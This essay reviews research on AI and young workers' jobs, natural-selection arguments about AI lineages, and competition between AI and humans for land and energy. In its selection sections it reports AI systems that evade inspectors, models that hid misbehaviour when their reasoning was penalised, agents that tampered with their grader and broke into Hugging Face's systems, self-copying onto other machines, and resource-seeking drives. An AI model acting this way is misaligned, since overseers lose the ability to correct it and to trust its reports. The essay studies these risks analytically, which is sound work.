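| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment rate | US graduates aged 22–25, whatever their occupation | The previous four summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees |
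| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires and terminations | Young workers in France | Less exposed occupations, since the end of 2022 |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Junior share of the workforce | Foreign affiliates of AI adopters, in 41 countries | Similar affiliates of non-adopters |

Hiring can fall sharply without reducing the number of people employed if departures fall too. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and each year it hires 20 and loses 20. If it hires only 14 and only 14 leave, it still has 100 young employees, even though it hired 30% fewer people. The French results roughly fit this pattern. In the US payroll data, hiring of exposed young workers fell by more than departures did, so the number employed fell as well.

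Unemployment can also stay flat while exposed occupations shrink. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant counts as employed. The growth of less exposed jobs in the ADP data suggests that some young people have made similar switches, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. Neither study follows individuals, so this is a guess. Much of the gap in the payroll data had already opened by summer 2025, so Fairlie and Wu's baseline years already include part of any gradual decline. A survey with few people in each narrow group could also miss a modest rise in unemployment.

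Studies of whole sectors can show even more positive results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure to AI was associated with higher sector-level employment in US data up to 2024, and Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right if firms added experienced workers faster than they cut back on early-career ones.

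### Is AI the cause?

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the decline began too early for AI to be its main cause. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the two economists, who work at Google, say it began months before ChatGPT's release. They blame interest rates, which the US central bank raised by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023. Firms that stop expanding because of higher rates usually stop hiring beginners first.

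Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, while construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They conceded part of the point about timing. Once they allowed for changes affecting whole firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. In the August revision, adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 points. This is not decisive because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. The interest-rate explanation is harder to reconcile with the fact that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

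Earlier over-hiring is another possible explanation. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) considers recent job losses in information technology, finance and professional services consistent with a correction after unusually strong growth. American data show a similar boom. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by 13 points up to mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 or so took relative employment below its starting level. Removing technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the result. Employers' own explanations are of limited help. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a French Treasury study, points out that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

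The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of the worsening job market for Americans aged 18 to 24 to falling job openings. This general slowdown in hiring explains why young people as a whole are struggling, but not why those in occupations exposed to AI are doing worse than the rest.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used official data on US industries up to the end of 2025. They calculated how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in industries exposed to generative AI had fallen relative to other industries, and subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. The result was a relative decline of about 16%. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for that of 2008–09, long before generative AI existed. Young people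 in these industries evidently do badly in downturns whether or not AI is involved, so the age pattern alone is weak evidence that AI is responsible. However, exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas this time employment of older workers held up.

Adjusting for education weakens the American estimate the most. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. One interpretation is that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt graduates. But AI may be best at the knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

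Remote work is also hard to separate from AI, because jobs that people can do from home tend to be ones that a language model can help with. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in summer 2026 in occupations that allow remote work. In the payroll data, however, even among occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, those more exposed to AI grew more slowly.

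AI has probably contributed to the decline, particularly since 2024. Interest rates and pandemic over-hiring don't obviously explain why the losses are largest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. The fall in the most exposed fifth was also steepest, at about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use per worker. None of these studies can measure AI's share of the decline, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

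### Which theories the data can test

If AI did cause part of the fall in entry-level hiring, employers are already using it instead of people for some tasks. That would rule out the claim that AI only makes workers more productive, and it would fit the finding that AI helps some workers while replacing others.

In the worked example from Imas and colleagues, competition from AI lowered people's incomes, but everyone kept their jobs. So far the American data show the reverse, with fewer jobs for young people and little change in base pay. Employers may be slow to adjust salaries. Or AI may be taking over the simpler tasks, leaving fewer but more demanding jobs. In that case, the drop in jobs would push pay down and the harder work would push it up, and the two effects would roughly cancel.

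Entry-level hiring data don't test Barnett's and Restrepo's forecasts, which are about an economy in which AI can do all work. One would expect junior hiring to fall whether AI is on its way to learning every job or never gets beyond routine office tasks. Healthy employment figures wouldn't refute the forecasts either, since in Korinek's baseline scenario wages rise before they collapse.

Firms are also still learning to use the technology. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey from early 2026 and found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle, named by 38% of firms, was a lack of uses for it. The surveyed firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

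Labour's share of income would be a better test of the long-run forecasts. Both models imply that it falls towards zero as AI labour expands. If the share held steady for many years while AI took over one kind of work after another, that would count against both models. A falling share would be weaker evidence for them, because the share can also fall for other reasons, such as the growing market power of large firms.

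The pay of experienced workers, including bonuses, may be the best early indicator of full automation. One explanation for their resilience is that they rely on knowledge gained through practice, while AI has mostly learned what people have written down. Full automation will look much more likely if AI acquires that knowledge too and the premium for experience disappears in one occupation after another. If the premium lasts for years after AI matches experienced people on tests, employers are probably paying for something the tests don't measure. Economists would also have to account for supply, because firms that train fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced people in ten years, which could raise the pay of those who remain even as AI improves.

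One could distinguish Barnett's forecast from Restrepo's by comparing wages with the prices of land and energy. If wages fell and rents rose rapidly in an economy where AI did most of the work, that would favour Barnett's model, in which fixed resources hold wages down.

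## Natural selection among AI systems

Some AI systems will spread faster than others. Developers copy the models that do well, build new versions from them and retire the rest. Several writers argue that this is a form of natural selection and that humans will be among the losers.

### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*. In plain terms they are:

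1. *Variation.* Members of a population differ in their traits.
2. *Differential fitness.* Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness.

None of this requires genes or living things. Nor does the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one round of copying to the next:

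Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·δ)] / w̄

Here z is a member's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. δ is how much a member's copies differ from it in the trait, and E(w·δ) is the average of w times δ. So a trait becomes more common if its bearers leave more copies, or if copying tends to produce it.

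Suppose 80 of 100 AI systems are compliant, meaning they behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. The other 20 are evasive and hide some of what they do. Each compliant system leaves one copy on average. Each evasive system leaves 1.5, perhaps because cutting corners unseen makes it look more productive. The next round contains 80 compliant systems and 30 evasive ones, so the evasive share rises from 20% to 27%. If z is 1 for an evasive system and 0 for a compliant one, the covariance is 0.08 and average fitness is 1.1, so the equation also gives a rise of about 7 percentage points. After three more rounds, evasive systems would be in the majority.

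Now suppose human inspectors delete half of the evasive copies, which cuts the fitness of evasive systems to 0.75. That leaves 15 evasive systems out of 95, or 16%. With these numbers, evasion becomes rarer as long as the inspectors remove more than a third of the evasive copies.

The second term in the equation can undo the inspectors' work. If 5% of the compliant systems' copies turn evasive after the inspection, perhaps because further training for a particular customer weakens a safeguard, then 19 of the 95 systems are evasive. That brings the evasive share back to 20%, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

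### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Its argument has seven steps:

1. There will be many AI agents with different goals and abilities, because customers want different things.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others.
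4. Competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken human control over which agents spread.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the usual exceptions will not protect humans.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.
7. If those agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, which are easy to meet. Even a model that developers train from scratch reuses earlier designs and data, which is enough for heredity. Hendrycks notes that musical genres and car designs also meet the conditions, so meeting them does not indicate danger. The argument depends much more on steps 4 and 5.

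Hendrycks supports step 5 with the example of two agents. One has the instruction never to break the law, and the other has the instruction not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so on average it will earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks then considers why animals sometimes help one another, and argues that the same mechanisms would leave humans out:

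- Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and very capable AI systems might gain little from people.
- Kin selection favours helping relatives, and people are more closely related to cows than to any AI.
- Group selection favours groups that cooperate well, and groups made up only of AI systems might do better without human members.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. By that standard, an AI system that takes over an accountant's work is behaving selfishly even if it does what the employer asked. A chatbot is also behaving selfishly if it charms its users so much that they would protest if the company shut it down. Hendrycks adds that selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent can spread its information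 by sacrificing itself for its copies.

The broad definition makes step 6 easier to accept but step 7 harder to reach. Under this definition, a world full of selfish AI systems could contain only very popular accounting software. A loss of human control requires agents that resist correction or take power, and the examples of the accountant and the chatbot provide no evidence of such agents.

### Humans are not part of the population

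Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation are about which members of a population spread relative to the others. In steps 1 to 3, that population is AI agents. To compare AI systems with humans, Hendrycks instead lists abilities. Computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think about each second of a conversation. AI systems could read everything on a subject, keep up relationships with millions of other AI systems and copy themselves perfectly, while a human takes nine months to be born and about 20 years to raise.

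Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will be more "capable and fit than humans", but only the last item on the list, fast copying, has much to do with fitness. More capable systems do not necessarily spread faster. People outperform chickens at almost everything, but chickens outnumber people roughly three to one because people breed them.

Even a huge increase in the number of AI systems wouldn't by itself reduce the number of people. In a world with one AI agent per person, humans are 50% of all agents. If the AI agents multiply tenfold and the human population stays the same, the human share falls to 9%. Humans need not lose any power either, if the AI agents do as they are told. In the earlier example, evasive AI systems gained share at the expense of compliant ones, and the calculation would be the same for any number of humans.

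Selection among AI systems leads to human losses only if some further condition holds. AI systems might use up resources that people need to live, which ecologists call competitive exclusion when one species does it to another. Or the systems that spread might be ones that fight for control. Hendrycks's argument is more useful for the second possibility, because it gives a reason to expect that the AI systems people have to deal with will be hard to control. Hendrycks also treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI over humans, but a machine can take someone's job without affecting how many people there are.

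### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only minimum requirements. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the standard cases in biology. In those cases, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, most changes are small, and success depends on an individual's own features.

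AI development differs from biological evolution. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so a new model can have many "parents" or none in particular. Engineers also make large changes at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent designers direct the process. An engineer has some idea of what a change will do before making it, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects.

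Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between selection among existing variants, the inheritance of learned improvements, and search that the AI agents themselves direct. A process that is less Darwinian in this sense isn't necessarily safer. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems that inherit what their predecessors learned could evolve much faster than animals, which have to wait for useful mutations.

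The more important part of the objection is about who does the selecting. In *domestication*, people choose which variants reproduce, based on the traits people want. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs. Breeders have ruthlessly selected against aggression towards people, so competition among dogs to reproduce has produced mostly friendly animals. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. If AI companies and their customers want obedient systems, even fierce competition between companies could make AI more obedient.

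Hendrycks anticipated this objection. Developers do choose which systems to copy, but a developer who wants to stay in business has to choose what sells or performs best. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection when competition determines the choice. This seems too hasty, because customers also pay for obedience. An accountant doesn't want software that hides transactions, and a company that sells such software will lose customers once they find out.

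Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points to AI models' improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. But scores would also improve if selection were merely making models better at passing tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites some evidence that this can happen. In one experiment, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving and hid it. Dog breeders rarely had this problem because they could easily identify dogs that bit.

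Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, selection would favour those best at surviving and eliminating their competitors. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger to human societies.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the debate moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, two Hungarian biologists, and Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, warned about "evolvable AI", whose components and learning rules can evolve. Their abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two settings. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as in domestication. In an "ecosystem" setting, selection arises from an open environment and human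 control weakens.

Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from simulations such as Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, then parasites of those parasites, along with forms of deception. These programs were far simpler than any modern AI system, so cheating can evolve without intelligence.

The three authors think AI development is gradually moving towards the ecosystem setting. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite the code of a programming agent, tests the new version and may later use it as a parent. In a PNAS commentary condensed from *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents have offspring. That is true, but an agent that successfully cheated on those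 tests would have just as many offspring as one that solved the problems.

Boudry and the three authors also disagree about whether breeding keeps AI under control. Farmers select animals for milk or wool, which has little effect on how easy the animals are to manage, but developers select AI systems for intelligence. The three authors worry that this closes the gap in intelligence that makes human control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at programming and planning might help a system deceive an inspector or break into a computer, while skill at chess would not.

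When anyone can download and modify a model, the authors think the result looks more like evolution in the wild than selective breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and argues that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. His argument is reassuring about traits that only some breeders want, but less so about a trait that helps a model under almost any selection criterion, such as a tendency to make its work look better than it is.

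*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) emphasises that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million uses a day would produce about ten disasters daily. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* accepts that developers may not understand what they are selecting, but points out that animal breeders didn't understand genetics either. The stakes were lower for animal breeders, however, because a badly bred sheep could do little harm beyond the farm.

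The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Copying alone is also not natural selection, which requires inherited differences that affect how well the copies spread. But an AI system that can copy itself onto other people's machines could make possible the move from breeding to an ecosystem.

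Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, and supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The remaining disagreement is about how bad the result would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently and well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones. However, Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutating. The absence of a catastrophe during decades of viruses that mostly don't evolve is therefore only limited evidence about AI systems that would evolve.

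Regulators would need to be able to tell when a system is close to this point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code
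- whether rewards, market performance or the need to avoid detection favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing

The first four closely match Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth is about whether selection could continue without human supervision. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of the items they list are yes-or-no rules. For instance, they don't say how many unsupervised copies would be too many.

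### Helping humans as insurance

People might lose control over how AI systems reproduce and still have something that those systems need. Lo and Zhao, two researchers at MIT, model this situation. Their population consists of AI *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power that runs a copy of a model. Instances that share the same model and infrastructure form a *lineage*. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance can either provide a service to humans and replicate less, or put everything into making more copies. They call the first action "aligned" and the second "self-directed", so alignment in their model refers to what an instance does, not to its aims.

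Natural selection favors helping humans only if helping gives an AI lineage some advantage that its competitors don't share. Richer, healthier people can support more AI, but they would support every lineage, including those that never helped, and the lineage that did the work would fall behind.

Lo and Zhao attribute the advantage of helping people to shared failures. The instances of a lineage depend on the same model and infrastructure, so a hidden flaw or a power cut can disable all of them at once. If people are more likely to restore the instances that have helped them, helping people acts as insurance against these failures.

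Suppose that a self-directed instance doubles in a normal cycle and that helping reduces this growth by 10%. A shared failure occurs in one cycle out of 20. Instances cannot restore themselves, and after a failure people restore one copy of each helpful instance and no self-directed ones.

| Share of instances that help | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, failure | Simple average | Long-run growth factor |
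|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0: extinct at the first failure |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The lineage that never helps has the best average but is certain to die out eventually, and its chance of lasting 100 cycles is below 1%. The lineage in which half the instances help grows fastest in the long run, because growth compounds and one very bad cycle can cancel many good ones.

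The general formula for the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/(2s−1) − (1−p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s−1)

where p is the probability of a failure and c is the cost of helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1−s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The ratio h_A/h_H is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what humans can do for it. (A result below zero means that no helping is favoured, and a result above one means that all instances help.)

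The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is subtracted because inaccurate humans also restore instances that never helped, and the third is subtracted because insurance is worth less to a lineage that can repair itself. In the example, if the lineage cannot restore itself at all, selection favours some helping only when people's accuracy is above about 74%. If accuracy is perfect, selection favours some helping only while the lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 53% of human capacity. If failures occur in one cycle in 50 instead of one in 20, these thresholds become 86% and 20%.

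Problems that are tolerable separately can also add up. If accuracy is 90% and self-restoring ability is 20% of human capacity, the favoured share in the original example falls from 50% to 14%.

The mixed strategy works only if instances of a lineage act independently, but copies of the same model may well behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, selection would generally favour either complete alignment or none. The formula also assumes that helping goes unrewarded in normal times. When people reward helpful instances enough to offset what they lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time, even without the insurance. Commercial AI today arguably fits that case better, since its developers earn money by selling useful services.

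### Why alignment might not last

A lineage that needs insurance against failures could provide its own by building backup systems. In the example, each copy that a lineage gives up in a normal cycle to help humans saves it five copies in a failure. If giving up a copy to build backup systems ever saves more than five, selection favours self-reliance, and the favoured amount of helping drops abruptly to zero.

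Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances, and an instance's own ability to recover is worth 10% of the human help it can expect. If the population grows tenfold, each instance can expect a tenth as much help, so its own ability to recover is worth 100% of that help, well past the threshold of 53%. If the population can keep growing without human help, alignment disappears permanently.

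People might also stop targeting their help, because finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, and people benefit even when somebody else does it. In the model, humans who make the effort have fewer descendants than those who don't, unless they receive some extra benefit and enough others are doing the same. This part is less convincing because it treats careful evaluation as an inherited human trait, whereas societies usually pay for such work through taxes or fees, as they do with food inspection. Lo and Zhao recognise that institutions could change the result.

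Directly controlling which AI systems may reproduce also has problems. Lo and Zhao consider inspectors who misjudge 10% of instances and restrict the growth of any they judge to be self-directed. Helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping inspection altogether by 20%. Genuine helping then spreads fastest only if the penalty is between 12% and 56% of growth. Instances that ignore the inspectors do better if the penalty is lighter, while a heavier one reduces the growth of wrongly penalized honest instances so much that pretenders overtake them. Tougher screening always helped in the earlier example with evasive systems, but only because the inspectors never deleted a compliant system by mistake.

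Pretence and escape have some precedent. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents together devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Around 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Once control ends, alignment can fade quickly. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs remain fairly friendly because they descend from animals that people bred, and AI systems might likewise keep some of their training. But AI generations are short. Suppose there are 50 cycles in a human generation, people no longer distinguish between helpful and self-directed instances, and helping makes a lineage 5% smaller each cycle than it would otherwise be. In about 25 to 30 years, a lineage that always helps would then shrink to about 8% of its former size relative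 to one that never does.

### Why alignment might not be enough

Selection can favour some alignment but too little for humans to survive. To show this, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the human population. The population has its own growth rate, which aligned AI activity raises and self-directed AI activity lowers. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

Suppose self-directed activity does as much harm as an equal amount of aligned activity does good. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people then need at least half of all AI activity to be aligned. In the insurance example, a lineage that can restore itself at 10% of human capacity would be aligned only about 40% of the time. If AI also multiplies faster than people, without their help, the human population in the model eventually shrinks to zero, even though the AI systems remain useful.

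If AI systems instead depend entirely on people for repairs, fewer instances recover from each failure as the human population declines, so the AI population collapses and the human population recovers. Dependence therefore protects humans from extinction in this model even when alignment is too low for them to thrive. In intermediate cases, chance can decide the result. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times. In 52% of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations. In one of the simulations where it didn't, AI had too few early failures to hold it back, and it became abundant before people could grow numerous enough to keep it dependent on them.

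All these results assume that self-directed AI harms humans. Lo and Zhao do not derive this harm from an account of how AI systems would deprive people of food, land or energy, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Selection determines how much of the AI population is self-directed, while an additional equation makes self-directed AI harmful to people. If such systems used only computing power that nobody else needed, the harm would be zero, and by the same equation humans would survive no matter how little alignment resulted from selection.

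## Competing for land, energy and other scarce resources

The harm to people that Lo and Zhao assume in their model could come from competition for resources, since computers need land, electricity and often water that people also need. Ecologists have a standard way to work out how much competition of this kind a population can survive.

### How one population displaces another

In the textbook form of competitive exclusion, two species that compete for a single resource cannot coexist, and one of them disappears. *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (2016) traces the principle to the mathematician Vito Volterra, who formulated it in 1926. The Lotka–Volterra equations, partly named after him, describe two competing populations. For humans (H) and AIs (A) they are

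dH/dt = r_H · H · [1 − (H + αA) / K_H]

dA/dt = r_A · A · [1 − (A + βH) / K_A]

K_H is the number of humans the world could support if there were no AIs, and K_A is the number of AIs it could support if there were no humans. The r terms are how fast each population grows when resources are plentiful. α is the burden one AI places on humans, relative to the burden of one more human. It depends on how much an AI uses and how much of that people need. β is the burden one human places on AIs, relative to the burden of one more AI.

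To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the human population could reach 10 billion without AIs, and the AI population could reach 1,000 billion without humans. Suppose also that each human limits the AI population as much as one more AI would (β = 1).

| Burden of one AI on humans (α) | Humans who persist | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 9 billion | about 991 billion |
| 0.005 | about 5 billion | about 995 billion |
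| 0.02 | none | 1,000 billion |

At α = 0.001, the AIs use about as many resources as one billion extra people would. At α = 0.02, they use what 20 billion extra people would. The world can support only 10 billion, so the human population falls to zero. Humans die out once α × K_A reaches K_H, which happens here at α = 0.01.

A larger AI population has the same effect on humans as a greater overlap in resource use (α). Even if α stays at 0.001, humans disappear if the world can support 10,000 billion AIs. So if each AI uses a tenth as much of what people need but there are ten times as many AIs, humans are no safer.

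The speed of growth does not appear in this condition. *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)*, a robotics paper that borrows the equations, distinguishes four possible results, which depend only on the two K's and the two burdens. Speed mostly affects how long the result takes. With α at 0.02, AIs already at full numbers and r_H at 2% a year, the human population would take about 85 years to fall from 10 billion to 1 billion. Speed can affect who wins only if each population burdens the other so heavily that whichever is established first keeps the other out. In this example, that would require each human to burden AIs as much as 100 AIs do. Software's ability to copy itself in minutes is therefore, on its own, a poor reason to expect it to displace people.

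The model makes strong assumptions. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (2018) lists several that are common in proofs of exclusion, including that species affect each other only through resources, that every resource eventually runs out and that resources are of the same quality everywhere. People can make some of these assumptions false by growing more food or reserving farmland. *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection* (2007) objects that the Lotka–Volterra equations do not describe competition for resources, since they would look the same if the two species ate different foods and only interfered with each other. The equations do, however, follow from a model with explicit resources if those resources adjust quickly. The objection is still a useful warning, because α could equally represent pollution or violence, so the equations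 give the burden that would be fatal but not how AIs would come to impose it.

The equations also assume that nature sets K_A. At present, it is largely set by companies, which choose how many AI systems to run. In that respect, AI is closer to rival technologies competing for a market, another use of the equations that *Species competition* (2008) mentions.

### Outbidding and taking

There are two ways AI systems could come to use resources that people need. In *outbidding*, the owners of AI systems, or AI systems that hold property themselves, legally pay more for land, energy or food than other people can afford. In *taking*, AI systems use resources without permission.

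The effect of outbidding depends on whether anyone can produce more of the resource. Suppose a region's power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts, and its homes and businesses use 900 at a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. They cut their use by 13% each time the price doubles. A new data centre then buys 300 megawatts at whatever price it has to pay. If nobody can build more power stations, the price rises to about $176, at which point the other customers have cut back to 700 megawatts. If developers can add as much capacity as they like at $60, the price rises only to $60.

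Outbidding depends on property rights, since the highest bidder gets the land only if courts enforce the sale. It also depends on unequal ownership. A farmer who owns land near a planned data centre can sell it at a profit, while a tenant on the same land has to leave. In Barnett's wage model, rents similarly rise as wages fall.

Taxes could keep people from starving when AIs outbid them for scarce resources. Suppose a government taxes all land rent at 30% and divides the revenue among the residents. However high rents rise, that revenue is enough for the residents to rent 30% of the land. Outbidding can therefore starve people only if they own too little of the scarce resource and the government redistributes too little of the income from it.

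It also matters who owns the money an AI earns. The profits from a company's AI go to people, who can spend them on other people's services and whom a government can tax. An AI system that held property in its own right might spend everything on more computing power. Whether the law should let AI systems own property is a political choice, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the legal rules for AI agents among the open questions for economists.

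Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which ordinary market trading, without any theft, drives human consumption to zero. Machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. The price system therefore directs resources to the mutants, which spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI. The result would not follow if buyers could reliably identify the mutants.

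AI systems can take resources without the owners' consent only if property rights fail, either because nobody notices the theft or because nobody can stop it. Owning land then protects people no better than renting it. Taxes don't help either, since a system that ignores property law can ignore tax law too. An AI system could steal some computing time if an administrator was careless, but to deprive humanity of food, AI systems would have to defeat the states that defend farmland, which is a matter of conflict rather than economic competition.

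An AI system that outbid humans for some resources could find it easier to seize more. An AI system that had legally acquired power stations would be better placed to resist a government that later tried to reclaim them.

One experiment shows how much the rules can matter. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six language-model agents competing for three paid tasks a day. Each agent had to spend "energy" to keep going and dropped out when it had none left. In some worlds the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. In others they held the same election, but the software assigned the tasks at random.

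Where the leader controlled the work, inequality was 0.085 higher on an index where 0 means perfect equality. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how the agents supported one another. When Zhang and Shang let the agents carry on without energy, energy transfers between them fell from 41 to 1, but they kept competing for tasks. The agents competed for whatever was made scarce by the rules people had written. The software also enforced exclusive access to each task, so the experiment can show how agents compete within rules but not whether they would break them.

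### Evidence of outbidding: data centres

Technology companies are buying so much land, equipment and energy that they could affect other buyers. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined.

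These sums do not measure what anyone else has lost, since much of the money goes on specialised chips that no household wanted. The companies compete more directly with households for electricity and water, and that competition has become a political issue. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that nearly all the results went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

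The votes are good evidence that many people believe they are losing out, but weaker evidence that they are right. Electricity bills can rise because of fuel costs or grid repairs, even in places without data centres. Isolating the effect of data centres would require comparing prices in similar areas with and without them, and finding out who paid for the new power lines. If the region in the earlier example is typical, the effect will depend mostly on how fast new supply is added.

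People made the decisions on both sides. Executives ordered the data centres, and voters refused to have them nearby. No AI system was bidding for electricity for itself. The votes show that residents can still change the rules, at least locally, although a company that one town turns away may build in another.

### Why an AI agent might take resources

The usual argument that AI agents would take resources is that having more resources makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives his example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it play better, as would money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a reason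 to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because whoever gets a resource first can keep others from using it.

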